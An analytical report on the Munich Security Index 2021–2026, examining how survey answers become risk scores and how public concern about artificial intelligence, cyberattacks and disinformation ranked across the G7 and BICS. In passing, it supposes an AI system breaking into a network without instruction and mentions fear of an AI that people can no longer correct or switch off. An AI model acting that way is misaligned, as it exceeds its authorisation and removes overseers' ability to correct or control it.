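# Artificial intelligence, cyberattacks and disinformation in the Munich Security Index, 2021–2026

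## How the index turns survey answers into a ranking of risks

Each year, the Munich Security Index ranks the risks that people in eleven large countries think their own country faces. Around a thousand people per country rate some thirty risks, including forest fires and trade wars. The index converts their answers into a score for each risk and ranks the risks by score. The list has included "Autonomous robots/artificial intelligence" (the AI item, from here on), cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns since the first edition in 2021. The index therefore shows how much the public in these countries worries about artificial intelligence compared with the other risks on the list.

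The Munich Security Conference and Kekst CNC produce the index. The conference is a forum for debate on international security policy. It holds its main meeting in Munich in February and publishes the annual *Munich Security Report*. It commissions the index's data from Kekst CNC, which the Kyiv Independent (2024) describes as a global strategic communications consultancy.

The first edition appeared in June 2021 as an appendix to that year's report. In *Munich Security Index 2021*, Bunde, Eisentraut and colleagues (2021) wanted to find out where states might still work together, reasoning that governments will struggle to tackle a shared threat if their publics don't agree that it is one. They found little agreement outside climate and the environment. Kekst CNC also uses the numbers commercially. Its summary for businesses, *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026), recommends them as a sign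 of where public anxieties are forming that may later affect regulation and reputation.

According to the overview page of the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index*, the survey asks the same core risk questions every year, along with extra security policy questions that may change. The scores and ranks come from the core questions.

### Who answers

Each edition is dated by its year of publication. From the 2022 edition on, the poll took place the previous autumn, so the 2026 edition contains answers from November 2025.

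| Edition | Poll | Countries | People | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | February/March 2021 | G7 and BRICS, with Russia | 12,336 | 31 |
| 2022 | November 2021 | G7 and BRICS, with Russia | 12,000 | 31 |
| 2023 | 19 October–7 November 2022 (Ukraine: 8–28 November) | G7, BICS and Ukraine | 12,000 | 32 |
| 2024 | 24 October–16 November 2023 | G7 and BICS; Ukraine for selected questions only | 12,000 | 32 |
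| 2025 | 14–29 November 2024 | G7 and BICS | 11,000 | 33 |
| 2026 | 5–25 November 2025 | G7 and BICS | 11,099 | 32 |

The G7 countries are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. BRICS here means Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and BICS is the same group without Russia.

The organisers stopped polling in Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine because, according to the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2023* (2023), war and growing repression made meaningful polling there difficult and the answers possibly unreliable. Ukraine took Russia's place for one edition. Russian attacks on the power supply kept cutting Ukrainians off from the internet, so the pollsters added telephone interviews to the online ones. Kekst CNC's note on the method, *Munich Security Index 2023* (2023), adds that the quotas covered where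 people lived both before the war and at the time of the survey. A year later Ukrainians answered only selected questions, and the two latest editions have no Ukrainian sample.

Elsewhere, the pollsters use online panels. They fill quotas for gender, age, place of residence, education and income, then weight the answers to match the quotas exactly. (For the 2023 edition, the organisers mention only gender, age and region.) American and Chinese respondents do not rate their own country as a risk, so their lists are one item shorter than everyone else's.

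China stayed in the survey, but in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions the organisers warn that people in autocracies may not feel free to express their views, and that readers should treat the Chinese results with caution. In the first edition, Chinese respondents gave low scores to nearly everything, and the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2021* (2021) gave their confidence in their country's strength as a possible reason. Both explanations may be true, and the survey cannot distinguish between them. The caution also applies to the combined BICS results, since China is one of only four countries in that group.

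### Five questions, one score

For every risk on the list, respondents answer five questions. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) sets them out as follows.

| Component | What respondents judge | Answer scale | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | How great a risk it poses to their country | 0–10 | None |
| Trajectory | Whether the risk will grow or shrink in the next year | 1 (increase a lot) to 5 (decrease a lot) | Rescaled to 0–10 and reversed |
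| Severity | How bad the damage would be | 0–10 | None |
| Imminence | When it is likely to happen or become a major risk | 1 (now or in the next few months) to 8 (never) | Rescaled to 0–10 and reversed |
| Preparedness | How prepared their country is | 0–10 | Reversed |

The reversals ensure that a higher number means a more serious risk on all five questions. Kekst CNC then takes the national average for each question, adds the five averages with equal weight, and rescales the total from 0–50 to 0–100.

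For example, a hypothetical risk might average 6.0 for overall risk, 6.5 for trajectory, 6.2 for severity, 6.8 for imminence and 5.0 for preparedness after the reversal. These averages add up to 30.5 out of 50, and doubling that gives an index score of 61. A one-point change in the average answer to any question therefore moves the score by two points.

If the same people trusted their government to handle the risk and rated their country's preparedness at 8 instead of 5, but left their other answers unchanged, the 8 would count as 2.0 after the reversal. The sum would fall to 27.5 and the score to 55. A country that feels well prepared for every risk therefore gets lower scores on all of them, even if its people expect the same damage at the same time as everybody else, because the score is closer to a measure of the danger people feel unprepared for than of their fear.

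Preparedness matters most for China's scores. In the 2026 edition, only 8 percent of Chinese respondents considered their country unprepared for the risk from the United States, which was China's top risk with a score of just 38. But preparedness can lower a score by at most 20 points, so it can't explain the whole gap between China's top risk and Germany's, which scored 75.

The eight answers on the imminence scale are unevenly spaced in time (within months, one year, five, ten, twenty and thirty years, later than that, never), but an ordinary linear rescaling treats every step as equal. Moving a risk from one year away to within months therefore adds as much to the score as moving it from thirty years away to twenty. For a danger that many people place a decade or two ahead, the step from twenty years to ten adds about 1.4 points on the ten-point scale, or just under three points to the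 index score if every respondent made that change.

Beside each score, the country profiles give the percentage of respondents who expect the risk to happen or become major within five years (the imminence share) and the percentage who feel their country is unprepared. The score itself uses the averages of all answers, not these percentages. In the 2026 edition, the chart on the imminence of environmental risks counts only people who answered "now or within the next few months", so its percentages are far lower than the imminence shares in the profiles.

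### A score is not a rank

The organisers call the index score an absolute figure that readers can compare between countries and over time. A risk's rank depends on how its score compares with the others, so a risk can move up the ranking even when its score falls. In the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2024* (2024), Russia's score in the United Kingdom fell by 11 points, but Russia rose to first place because the scores for energy supply disruption and economic crisis fell further, by 25 and 18 points.

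In the middle of a list, a small change in score can also change a risk's rank considerably. In the Canadian profile of the 2026 edition, the risks in places 16 to 22 all score between 48 and 50. If the risk in 22nd place had scored three points more and the others had stayed the same, it would have come 16th. A three-point difference in the index score equals an average difference of 0.3 on each of the five ten-point questions. The gaps are wider at the ends of the list. Trade wars, at 68, lead the next risk by three points, and the European Union, in last place with 13, could gain 25 points and still be last.

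India's scores are bunched even more tightly, with 26 of the 32 risks between 41 and 53. Seven of them share a score of 43, so any ranking among those seven rests on decimals that the report doesn't print. A rise of six places therefore means much less in India than in a country with widely spread scores.

The printed margin of error, 3.1 percent, is the standard figure for a percentage near one half in a random sample of 1,000 people (1.96 × √(0.25/1000) ≈ 0.031). It is only a rough guide to the imminence shares, because people who join online panels are not a random sample. It does not apply to the index score, which is a sum of five averages, and still less to a risk's rank.

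Assuming that individual answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 points on the ten-point scale, the sampling margin for an index score is roughly 0.7 to 1.6 points, depending on how strongly each person's five answers correlate. The margin for a change between two polls is about 1.4 times as large. On this estimate, a change of one or two points from one edition to the next may well be noise, but a change of ten points is too large to be.

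The Munich Security Conference publishes aggregate rankings for two groups of countries, the G7 and the BICS. The 2026 edition gives the formula for a single country's score but not for combining the scores of several countries.

### Breaks in the series

The list of risks has changed several times. The second edition dropped "protectionism" and "access to food and water" and added "economic or financial crisis in your country" and "international organized crime". The 2023 edition added energy supply disruption. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2025* (2025) added divisions amongst major global powers, and the next year's edition dropped the coronavirus pandemic. Adding a risk lowers the rank of every risk that scores below it, even if people's views of those risks haven't changed, but it doesn't affect their scores.

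Changes to the list of risks have caused an error in the index's own publicity. Kekst CNC's *Munich Security Index 2022* (2022) announced that 27 of the 31 risks had risen since February/March 2021. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2022* (2022) names the four that had not, but two of them, economic crisis and organized crime, were not on the earlier list, so the correct count is 27 out of 29.

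The definition of feeling unprepared is less clear. According to the notes, it covers everyone who rated their country's preparedness below 6 in editions up to 2024, but only those who rated it below 4 in the 2025 and 2026 editions. For the same answers, the stricter cut-off could lower the share but not raise it. Yet the share of Germans who felt unprepared for Russia rose from 45 percent in the 2024 edition to 49 percent in the 2025 edition, and most other shares barely changed. Most likely, one of the two printed cut-offs is wrong and the calculation never changed.

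The 2024 edition mistakenly repeats the 2023 edition's imminence and unpreparedness shares for Canada and France, number for number. In France, the score for radical Islamic terrorism rose by 16 points between the two polls, but the printed share who thought it imminent stayed at 65 percent. For these two countries, the two columns are useless as evidence for autumn 2023, although the scores beside them did change.

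The printed trajectory scale also differs. Editions up to 2025 show a scale from 0 to 10, with 5 for no change, while the 2026 edition shows the five-step scale in the table above. The earlier editions may have printed the scale after conversion. If respondents did see a new scale, it would tend to raise scores wherever people expect a risk to grow, because someone who expects a slight increase might once have marked 6, and "increase a little" now converts to 7.5. Most scores in the 2026 edition went down, so a new scale is a poor explanation for the general fall.

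The index had two polls in 2021, and the ranking charts in recent editions measure change from the second, in a column headed "2021". In the 2025 edition, the organisers call this baseline the first iteration of the index. However, the same column is labelled "November 2021" in the 2024 edition, and it includes economic crisis and organized crime, which the February/March poll did not cover. Concern about most of the listed risks had grown between the two polls, so changes "since 2021" start from a higher level than the one in the first edition.

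The 2026 chart also omits the poll of autumn 2023. Its columns are 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025. The 2023 poll was the first after the release of ChatGPT, and in it the AI item rose everywhere except India and China. The charts in the 2024 and 2025 editions include the ranks from that poll.

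## Artificial intelligence as one of some thirty risks

### What the item asks

English-language editions of the index call the AI item "Autonomous robots/artificial intelligence". Respondents answer five questions about that phrase, which does not specify which machines are meant or what they might do.

Most other risks on the list are events, such as an economic crisis or the use of nuclear weapons, or conditions, such as rising inequality. The AI item names a technology without specifying an event or condition. The country entries also give only a name, such as "Iran", but their meaning is easier to guess, since their place on a list of security risks suggests that the question is about hostile acts.

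The question on severity shows the difficulty best. In the 2026 edition, the Munich Security Conference asks how bad the damage would be in "your country" if the risk "were to happen or become a major risk". It is much less clear what this would mean for artificial intelligence than for a food shortage, so respondents have to imagine an event of their own. Some will think of job losses. Others may think of autonomous weapons, which choose their targets without a human decision, especially as the name of the risk mentions robots first, or of loss of control, meaning an AI system that people can no longer correct or switch off. Loss of control would be unlikely to stop at a border, and it is unclear how much of it a respondent counts as a risk to Italy or Brazil in particular.

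These fears differ in when they would come true and how bad they would be, but the index combines such differences into a single score. In the invented example below, three people each have one of these fears in mind. The numbers are their answers converted to the ten-point scale.

| Fear | Overall risk | Trajectory | Severity | Imminence | Preparedness (reversed) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
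| Job losses, within a year | 6 | 7.5 | 5 | 8.6 | 6 | 66 |
| Autonomous weapons, within ten years | 7 | 7.5 | 8 | 5.7 | 5 | 66 |
| Loss of control, within twenty years | 6 | 5 | 10 | 4.3 | 8 | 67 |

The person worried about jobs expects moderate damage soon, and the person worried about loss of control expects the worst possible damage in twenty years, but their scores are only one point apart. People in a country could switch from one fear to the other between two polls without visibly changing its score, and a rising score doesn't show which fear has grown.

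The country profiles don't include the averages for the five separate questions, which would help a little to identify what people fear about AI. High severity with low imminence, for example, would suggest a fear other than job losses. Even the full set of averages could not distinguish between two fears that people expect to come true equally soon.

The item also combines two technologies, so a respondent who is relaxed about warehouse robots but alarmed by chatbots has to give one answer for both. The printed label has barely changed (a hyphen joined its two parts in the 2021 and 2023 editions, and a slash has since 2024), which helps when comparing scores over time. But the same words may bring different things to mind in different years. By autumn 2023, many people had typed questions to an AI system that could answer in fluent prose, which few had done by early 2021.

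### From the bottom of the list to the middle

Artificial intelligence started out as one of the least worrying risks in the index, ranking 27th of 31 in the first edition's overview chart, ahead of only Iran, North Korea, the United States and the European Union. The text of that edition mentions it among the risks that worried Canadians less, along with a breakdown of democracy and rapid cultural change.

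The aggregate rankings show the artificial intelligence item separately for the G7 and the BICS from November 2021 on. The ranking charts list the risks in order for the latest poll and print how many places each has moved since November 2021. The following places come from these two figures.

| Poll | G7 | BICS |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 29th of 31 | 23rd of 31 |
| October/November 2023 | 21st of 32 | 21st of 32 |
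| November 2024 | 22nd of 33 | 17th of 33 |
| November 2025 | 17th of 32 | 18th of 32 |

In November 2021, artificial intelligence worried people in the G7 less than any other risk on the list except the United States and the European Union. Four years later, it ranked above fifteen others, including the use of nuclear weapons, a future pandemic and the breakdown of democracy. Its gain of twelve places is the largest on the G7 chart in the 2026 edition, ahead of trade wars, which gained ten.

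The BICS initially ranked artificial intelligence six places higher than the G7 did, and their ranking moved less, so the main change over the four years is that the G7 caught up. The two groups were already level in 2023, but the BICS were five places ahead again a year later. In November 2025 the G7 led by one place, which is too small a difference to mean anything. A similar ranking doesn't imply similar worry, because each group's ranking compares AI only with other risks in the same countries.

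The poll of autumn 2022 is missing from the table because the charts print changes only for their latest poll. An indirect figure comes from Kekst CNC's executive summary of the 2024 index for the Munich Security Conference, which puts the AI item 19th "globally" in autumn 2023, up eight places. If that means up from the previous year, as it does for other risks in the same summary, the item was 27th in autumn 2022, before it jumped. (The G7 chart for 2023 also shows a rise of eight places, but measured from November 2021.)

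Artificial intelligence ranked 21st in both the G7 and the BICS but 19th across all eleven countries, because it was a moderate worry in both groups while several other risks were a serious worry in only one. Iran, for example, ranked 12th in the G7 and 30th in the BICS in that poll. Averaging over all the countries can easily place such a risk below one that is a moderate worry everywhere.

### The jump between autumn 2022 and autumn 2023

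In the country profiles, most of the change in the score for artificial intelligence came between the autumn 2022 and autumn 2023 polls, which can be compared for five countries.

| Country | Score, autumn 2022 | Score, autumn 2023 | Change | Change in the year before | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 38 | 53 | +15 | +3 | 30th to 15th |
| Canada | 42 | 55 | +13 | +3 | 28th to 12th |
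| United States | 41 | 52 | +11 | 0 | 29th–30th to 18th–20th |
| Brazil | 46 | 57 | +11 | −3 | 24th to 16th |
| Germany | 45 | 55 | +10 | +1 | 27th to 19th |

Changes this large can't be sampling noise. The year before, the score had moved by three points at most in any of these countries.

The British rise was the largest of any country surveyed, but it started from a low level, and Britons still ended up slightly less worried than Canadians and Germans. A risk's rank alone is a poor measure of how worried people are about it. Canadians and Germans both gave AI 55 points, the highest score in the G7, but it ranked 12th in Canada and 19th in Germany, where more of the other risks scored higher.

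In the United Kingdom, the item gained 15 index points and rose 15 places to 15th. The published figures agree but are easy to confuse, because the Munich Security Conference's text on the British results reports a rise of 15 index points, while Kekst CNC's summary reports a rise to 15th place with "+15" in brackets.

The Kekst CNC summary's figures for the United States conflict with the American profile. Two pages after the British result, the summary ranks cyberattacks as the third-biggest risk facing the United States and artificial intelligence as the 15th, again with "+15". In the American profile, the AI item has 52 points, tied with two other risks for places 18 to 20, after a rise of 11 points and roughly ten places. Cyberattacks were the top American concern that year. Most likely someone copied the British results into the passage on the United States. The earlier version refers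 only to "the country", which would make such a slip easy. The American figure of 15th place is best ignored.

There is a smaller contradiction about which countries saw the rise. The text on Brazil describes an upward trend in all the countries surveyed, while the text on the United Kingdom excludes India and China. The text on the United Kingdom must be right about China, because the organisers also report that Chinese concern fell for every risk on the list that year.

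### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Polling for the 2023 edition had ended on 7 November everywhere except in Ukraine, and the next poll began on 24 October 2023. The two polls therefore allow a comparison of opinion before and after the release. The organisers also suggest a connection, introducing the British result with the remark that ChatGPT had "burst into the public consciousness" that year.

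Other evidence besides the dates supports this explanation. The score had hardly moved the year before. It then rose in countries as different as Brazil and Canada while most risks on the list were falling, so a general increase in anxiety can't account for the rise. A change in the sample is also an unlikely cause. The pollsters started to mention quotas for education and income in the 2024 edition, but a different mix of respondents should have shifted many risks in the same direction, and instead 21 fell and ten rose.

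None of this proves that ChatGPT was the cause. There is only one poll on each side of its release, almost a year apart, so its effect cannot be separated from that of other AI developments in the same period. Competing chatbots appeared, and prominent researchers publicly warned that AI might threaten human survival. The British government hosted an international summit on AI safety on 1 and 2 November 2023, in the middle of the polling period. The summit could have contributed to the exceptional British rise, as could the low starting point. ChatGPT may have prompted much of this attention to AI, but the survey did not include a question about why respondents had changed their minds.

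India does not fit the simplest explanation, that access to ChatGPT raised concern about artificial intelligence, because people there could use it too and concern did not rise. China is less informative, since its scores fell across the range of risks after a spike the year before.

The country profiles do not show which of the five answers changed to produce the 15-point rise in the United Kingdom's AI score. If Britons had mainly come to see the danger as closer in time, that would fit a product they had just seen working. But the 2024 edition repeats the previous year's imminence and unpreparedness shares in the British, German, American and Brazilian profiles, as well as in the Canadian and French ones. For AI in the United Kingdom, both shares are identical in the two editions.

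### How much of the climb came from higher scores

The AI item's higher rankings in autumn 2023 may partly reflect falling scores for many other risks, as well as its own higher scores. In the United Kingdom, for example, the score for food shortages fell by 21 points that year.

The AI item can move up the ranking because its own score rises or because other risks' scores fall. Putting its old score into the new list separates the two effects. In the United Kingdom, its 38 points from autumn 2022 would have placed it 29th in autumn 2023, one place higher than before, so the other fourteen places it gained came from its own rise in score. Putting its new score of 53 into the old list instead would have placed it between 17th and 19th, which leaves two to four places for the fall of other risks. By either method, most of the gain came from its own score. In Canada, the old score of 42 would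 have left it where it was, in 28th place. In Germany, with its old score, it would have risen two places instead of eight.

The chart of score changes in the 2024 edition fits this result. It appears to rank the risks from largest average increase to largest decrease, and AI comes second, behind radical Islamic terrorism, which had surged after the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023.

The next poll looks different. For November 2024, the Munich Security Conference counts 20 risks that rose, two that held steady and ten that fell. The AI item is about 22nd in the corresponding chart, right at the border between rising and falling, so its average score across the eleven countries had hardly changed. People had neither got used to artificial intelligence nor become more afraid of it. Yet its place changed in both groups:

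- In the G7, it slipped from 21st to 22nd. Trade wars overtook it, energy supply disruption dropped below it, and the newly added item on divisions amongst major global powers entered the list above it. Without the new item, it would have stayed 21st.
- In the BICS, it rose from 21st to 17th. Five risks dropped below it (food shortages, mass migration, biological weapons, divisions amongst Western powers, and China), and the new item again came in above it.

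The gain of four places in the BICS thus looks like growing concern in a ranking chart, although there is little sign of it in the score changes. But the average covers all eleven countries, so a matching fall elsewhere could have offset a modest rise in the BICS.

The AI item's latest rise in the G7, from 22nd to 17th in November 2025, also depends on other risks. Five risks that ranked above it in 2024 ranked below it a year later: Iran, divisions amongst Western powers, and the use of nuclear weapons, biological weapons and chemical weapons. No risk moved from below it to above it. Dropping the coronavirus pandemic from the list did not affect the AI item's rank, because the pandemic had already ranked lower.

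Several of those five fell steeply. In Germany, the scores for the three kinds of weapons dropped by 14 to 17 points in a single year, so an AI item with an unchanged score would have passed them in the ranking.

It is harder to establish whether the score for artificial intelligence did stand still. Artificial intelligence comes a little above the middle in the 2026 edition's chart of score changes, but most risks fell in most countries that year, so its score did not necessarily rise. The text rules out a rise in two G7 countries. Canadians rated only trade wars and the United States as more serious risks than the year before, and in Japan cyberattacks were the only risk to increase. The score for artificial intelligence may well have risen in the United Kingdom or the United States, where more risks rose than fell.

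Artificial intelligence has risen twelve places in the G7's ranking of risks since 2021. The rise up to autumn 2023 reflects a large increase in concern, which is visible in the scores of individual countries. But the five places gained in 2025 could have come about without anyone in the G7 becoming more worried about artificial intelligence.

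## Cyberattacks and disinformation, and where they overlap with artificial intelligence

### What the two items name

"Cyberattacks on your country" and "Disinformation campaigns from enemies" have kept the same wording since the first poll in early 2021. Both refer to things people do. The cyberattack item specifies the target but not the attacker, so one respondent may think of a foreign intelligence service and another of a criminal gang holding a hospital's computers to ransom. Respondents also have to decide whether an attack on a single company is an attack on their country.

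The disinformation item is narrower because it covers only campaigns by enemies. These enemies need not be foreign, but Kekst CNC's 2024 summary for the Munich Security Conference discusses the item together with "the propaganda of hostile states", and most respondents probably thought of foreign enemies too.

The list identifies some dangers, including cyberattacks and disinformation, by what somebody does, whatever tools they use. It identifies only artificial intelligence by the technology involved, without specifying an act or who commits it. Breaking into a network is a cyberattack whether or not the attacker uses artificial intelligence. The same event can therefore belong under both artificial intelligence and one of the other two items.

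### Cyberattacks take first place in the G7

| Poll | Cyberattacks, G7 | Cyberattacks, BICS | Disinformation, G7 | Disinformation, BICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 4th | 8th | 12th | 12th |
| October/November 2022 | 7th | – | – | – |
| October/November 2023 | 2nd | 4th | 9th | 7th |
| November 2024 | 1st | 4th | 8th | 8th |
| November 2025 | 1st | 8th | 3rd | 7th |

Most of these rankings come from the ranking charts. The seventh place for cyberattacks in 2022 comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Munich Security Conference* (2026), a news report on the latest edition. Digital Watch's *2024 Munich Security Report* (2024) supports it, reporting that cyberattacks rose five places to second a year later. The only 2022 figure for disinformation covers all countries together. Kekst CNC's summary ranks disinformation sixth in autumn 2023, up six places, so it must have been 12th the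 year before.

Cyberattacks dipped in the G7 ranking in 2022 because respondents became more worried about Russia, which had invaded Ukraine that February, and about an economic crisis. By the autumn, both ranked above cyberattacks. Cyberattacks moved back up as those fears eased.

The scores in the country profiles show how much of the later climb reflects greater concern.

| Country | Autumn 2022 | Autumn 2023 | November 2024 | November 2025 |
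|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 74 | 70 | 76 | 75 |
| United Kingdom | 61 | 61 | 69 | 74 |
| Japan | 67 | 72 | 69 | 70 |
| France | 62 | 65 | 69 | 66 |
| United States | 64 | 65 | 66 | 66 |
| Italy | 65 | 64 | 67 | 61 |
| Canada | 61 | 63 | 67 | 60 |
| Simple average | 65 | 66 | 69 | 67 |

Between 2022 and 2023, cyberattacks rose five places in the G7 ranking, almost entirely because other risks' scores fell. The average score for cyberattacks rose by only about one point. The following year, it rose by three points, with increases in every country except Japan. In 2025 the average slipped, but cyberattacks stayed in first place because the scores of most other risks fell further.

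Concern grew most clearly in the United Kingdom, where it rose 13 points in two years. In Canada, it rose four points and then fell by seven.

Several countries show how little a first place can say about the direction of concern:

- In Germany, cyberattacks took first place in 2025 although their score had fallen by a point. Russia and mass migration, which had shared the lead with 78 points, both fell by at least six.
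- In Japan, a score of 72 was only enough for third place in 2023, behind Russia and China. Two years later 70 was enough for first. Cyberattacks were also the only risk that the Japanese rated as more serious than the year before, but the increase was a single point.
- In the United States, cyberattacks came first in the first edition and again in the 2024 and 2025 editions. In the 2026 edition they dropped to third with exactly the same score, because political polarization and an economic crisis had both risen to 67.

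In the 2026 edition, cyberattacks score 75 in Germany, 74 in the United Kingdom and 70 in Japan. Infosecurity Magazine misreads these scores as the percentages of respondents who identified cyberattacks as one of their nation's most serious risks. The edition doesn't give that share, but the Munich Security Conference does print the share who expect cyberattacks within five years: 73 percent in Germany, 71 percent in the United Kingdom and 60 percent in Japan.

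### Other risks make room

In November 2021, cyberattacks ranked fourth among risks in the G7, behind climate change, extreme weather and forest fires, and the destruction of natural habitats. Four years later, cyberattacks ranked first, with all three of those risks now below them. The environmental scores fell steeply in some countries. In Italy, climate change fell by ten points and extreme weather by twelve between the last two polls.

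The fading of the pandemic did nothing for cyberattacks over the same period, because the coronavirus and a future pandemic already ranked just below them, in fifth and sixth place. It did help disinformation, which started in 12th. Of the eleven risks then above it, only cyberattacks and an economic crisis still were in November 2025. The other nine were:

- the three environmental risks
- the two pandemic risks, one of which had left the list altogether
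- rising inequality, radical Islamic terrorism, mass migration and China

So more than half of the nine places that disinformation gained came from the environment and the pandemic moving out of the way.

This matters most for disinformation's latest jump, from eighth to third in a single year, when it passed the three environmental risks, Russia and mass migration. Over the same year, its score rose by three points in the United Kingdom, stayed at 67 in Germany, fell in France and Canada, and did not rise in Japan. Worry about disinformation therefore hardly surged across the G7.

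Valentin Weber, a research fellow at the German Council on Foreign Relations, offered a different explanation for the high rank of cyberattacks in the 2024 edition. According to Digital Watch, he argued that cyber and climate risks both stay near the top because they are systemic, unlike a passing crisis such as the pandemic. Later G7 polls support this for cyberattacks but not for climate change, which had dropped to sixth by November 2025.

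### The BICS rank the two the other way round

Environmental risks have stayed at the top in the BICS, so cyberattacks could not gain there in the same way. Cyberattacks rose from eighth to fourth by 2023, held that place for a year and then fell back to eighth as an economic crisis, rising inequality, organized crime and disinformation overtook them. Disinformation now ranks one place higher than cyberattacks in the BICS and two places lower in the G7. The one-place gap in the BICS is too small to support a conclusion, but the two groups' rankings of cyberattacks have clearly diverged.

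Concern also varies widely within the BICS. In the 2026 edition, cyberattacks scored 61 in South Africa and 60 in Brazil, about the same as in Italy and Canada. India's score was 49, and China's can't have been above 28, the score of the third-ranked risk there. India and China therefore account for most of the lower concern in the BICS as a group.

Confidence in the state's defences partly explains the lower scores for cyberattacks in China and India, because feeling prepared directly lowers the score. In the first edition, the Munich Security Conference found that 76 percent of Chinese and 68 percent of Indian respondents thought their country well prepared for cyber threats, against an average of 38 percent. In autumn 2023 cyberattacks still ranked second among the risks in India and joint first in China, where two other risks also scored 42.

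Brazil's score for disinformation rose by two points to 68 in November 2025, higher than in any G7 country, while its score for cyberattacks fell by four points. In early 2021, 68 percent of Brazilians already saw disinformation campaigns as a significant risk, as did 65 percent of Indians and South Africans, compared with 53 percent across all the countries surveyed.

### Disinformation is close at hand but not at the top

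In the 2026 edition, 70 percent of Germans and 68 percent of Britons thought disinformation would happen or become a major risk within five years. Among Germans, only cyberattacks had a higher share. Yet disinformation ranked ninth in Germany by score, so the answers to the other questions must have lowered its ranking. Perhaps Germans expect less damage from it than from a risk such as an economic crisis.

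In the United States, disinformation ranked fifth among the risks, with a score of 61, in the run-up to the presidential election. A year later, in November 2024, its score had slipped to 59, but it ranked third because concern about some of the risks previously above it had fallen further. The Munich Security Conference misleadingly describes this as a rise in concern about disinformation.

### Hard cases

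Some people may fear that artificial intelligence will be used to attack or deceive their country. The wording of the survey's three items makes it reasonably clear in some cases where that fear would appear, but gives no indication in others.

| Case | Cyberattacks | Disinformation | AI item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign state spreads a faked video of a politician, made with AI | No | Yes | Possibly |
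| A criminal breaks into a power company's network with an AI tool | Yes | No | Possibly |
| A domestic party spreads a false story, written by its own staff | No | Only if "enemies" includes opponents at home | No |
| A domestic party spreads a false story, written by AI | No | Only if "enemies" includes opponents at home | Possibly |
| An AI system breaks into a network without any instruction to do so | Yes | No | Yes |
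| A chatbot mistakenly tells voters the wrong date for an election | No | No | Yes |

The faked video closely matches the wording of the disinformation item, since it involves an enemy and a campaign to deceive. A respondent might also count it under the AI item because the technology made the video cheap to make and convincing, but someone who regards AI as merely the latest propaganda tool has no reason to. Similarly, the break-in at the power company is plainly a cyberattack, but whether it is also a risk from AI depends on how much the respondent thinks the tool contributed.

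A false story spread by a domestic party does not clearly fit any one item in the index. Respondents who take "enemies" to mean foreign powers will leave it out of the disinformation item, however worried they are about it. They may instead count it under political polarization or the breakdown of democracy, or not count it at all. If AI wrote the story, they may also count it under the AI item, although the harm to the public may be the same.

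The last two cases fit the AI item most clearly because no person intends the harm. They aren't necessarily typical of what respondents have in mind, and a break-in by an AI system that nobody instructed to do it would still be a cyberattack.

Respondents rate each risk separately, so the same fear can count twice. Suppose two people are equally worried about faked videos from abroad. One rates the overall risk at 8 out of 10 for both disinformation and AI. The other rates disinformation at 8 but AI at only 3, having already counted the videos under disinformation. Their AI scores differ by five points only because they classified the same worry differently.

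The AI item is therefore an incomplete measure of concern about artificial intelligence. Some concern about how AI is used will appear only under cyberattacks or disinformation, so the AI item alone would miss it. Some will appear under two items at once, so adding the three scores would count it twice.

### Do the three move together?

The subjects also overlap in the organisers' publications. The analysis in the first edition puts cyberattacks, autonomous robots and AI under one heading, introduces them as modern weapon systems, and covers disinformation separately. Kekst CNC's 2024 summary discusses cyberattacks in its chapter on AI, "Robots on the rise", and repeats the figures for cyberattacks and AI in its chapter on disinformation.

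The scores suggest that the public sees AI as a partly separate risk from cyberattacks and disinformation. When concern about AI jumped in autumn 2023, by 15 points in the United Kingdom and ten in Germany, the score for cyberattacks didn't change in the United Kingdom and fell by four points in Germany. British concern about disinformation rose by two points at most. Japan's five-point rise in concern about cyberattacks that year was the largest in the G7. A year later, concern about cyberattacks rose by eight points in the United Kingdom and six in Germany, while the average score for AI across the eleven countries hardly changed.

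The scores should have moved more closely together if respondents had treated the AI item as another name for cyberattacks or disinformation. A complete overlap is therefore unlikely, but the scores can't show how large the partial overlap is. Someone who already rated cyberattacks at 8 out of 10 might learn that attackers now use AI and leave the 8 unchanged. Part of their fear would then be about AI, but the score wouldn't reflect it. Pollsters could measure that part only by asking people who worry about cyberattacks or disinformation how much of their worry is about AI, and the index has no such question.

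## How the Munich Security Reports read the results

Each edition of the index opens with an analysis in which the organisers choose a main story from about thirty risks. The table shows their choice for each year and whether they also discussed the three technology risks. For 2021 it covers the whole appendix, and for 2022 it also covers the introduction to that year's *Munich Security Report*.

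| Edition | Main story | Cyberattacks | Disinformation | AI item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Fragmentation, with agreement mainly on the environment | Discussed | Discussed | Discussed |
| 2022 | "Collective helplessness" | Named among the rising risks | Named among the rising risks | Not mentioned |
| 2023 | Russia's war against Ukraine | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 2024 | The fading effect of the war | Top concern in China and the United States | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
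| 2025 | Polarized views of the major powers | Fourth across all countries | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 2026 | The United States and trade wars | In the G7's top three | In the G7's top three | Not mentioned |

### A different story every year

Only the first edition discusses artificial intelligence in its general analysis. The Munich Security Conference reported that 39 percent of all respondents expected the risk from autonomous robots and AI to grow within a year, and that Indians were the most concerned, at 61 percent. The only figure highlighted in the Chinese profile is that 38 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI was likely to become a major risk within five years.

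The item received this attention despite ranking 27th because the organisers commented on almost every risk on the list that year, down to the European Union in last place. Later editions do not go through the risks one by one.

A year later, *Turning the Tide* (Bunde, Eisentraut and colleagues, 2022) took its main idea from psychology. In experiments in the 1960s, dogs that had learned to expect an electric shock lay down and endured it, even when they could have escaped over a low barrier. Bunde and colleagues feared that whole societies might similarly give up on problems such as climate change and the pandemic.

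The report's evidence for this came mostly from extra questions, not from the index scores. In eight of the twelve countries, more than half of respondents agreed that they felt helpless in the face of global events. The report describes this collective helplessness as "emerging", but the question was new, so there were no earlier answers to compare. None of the extra questions charted in the introduction and the index chapter was about artificial intelligence.

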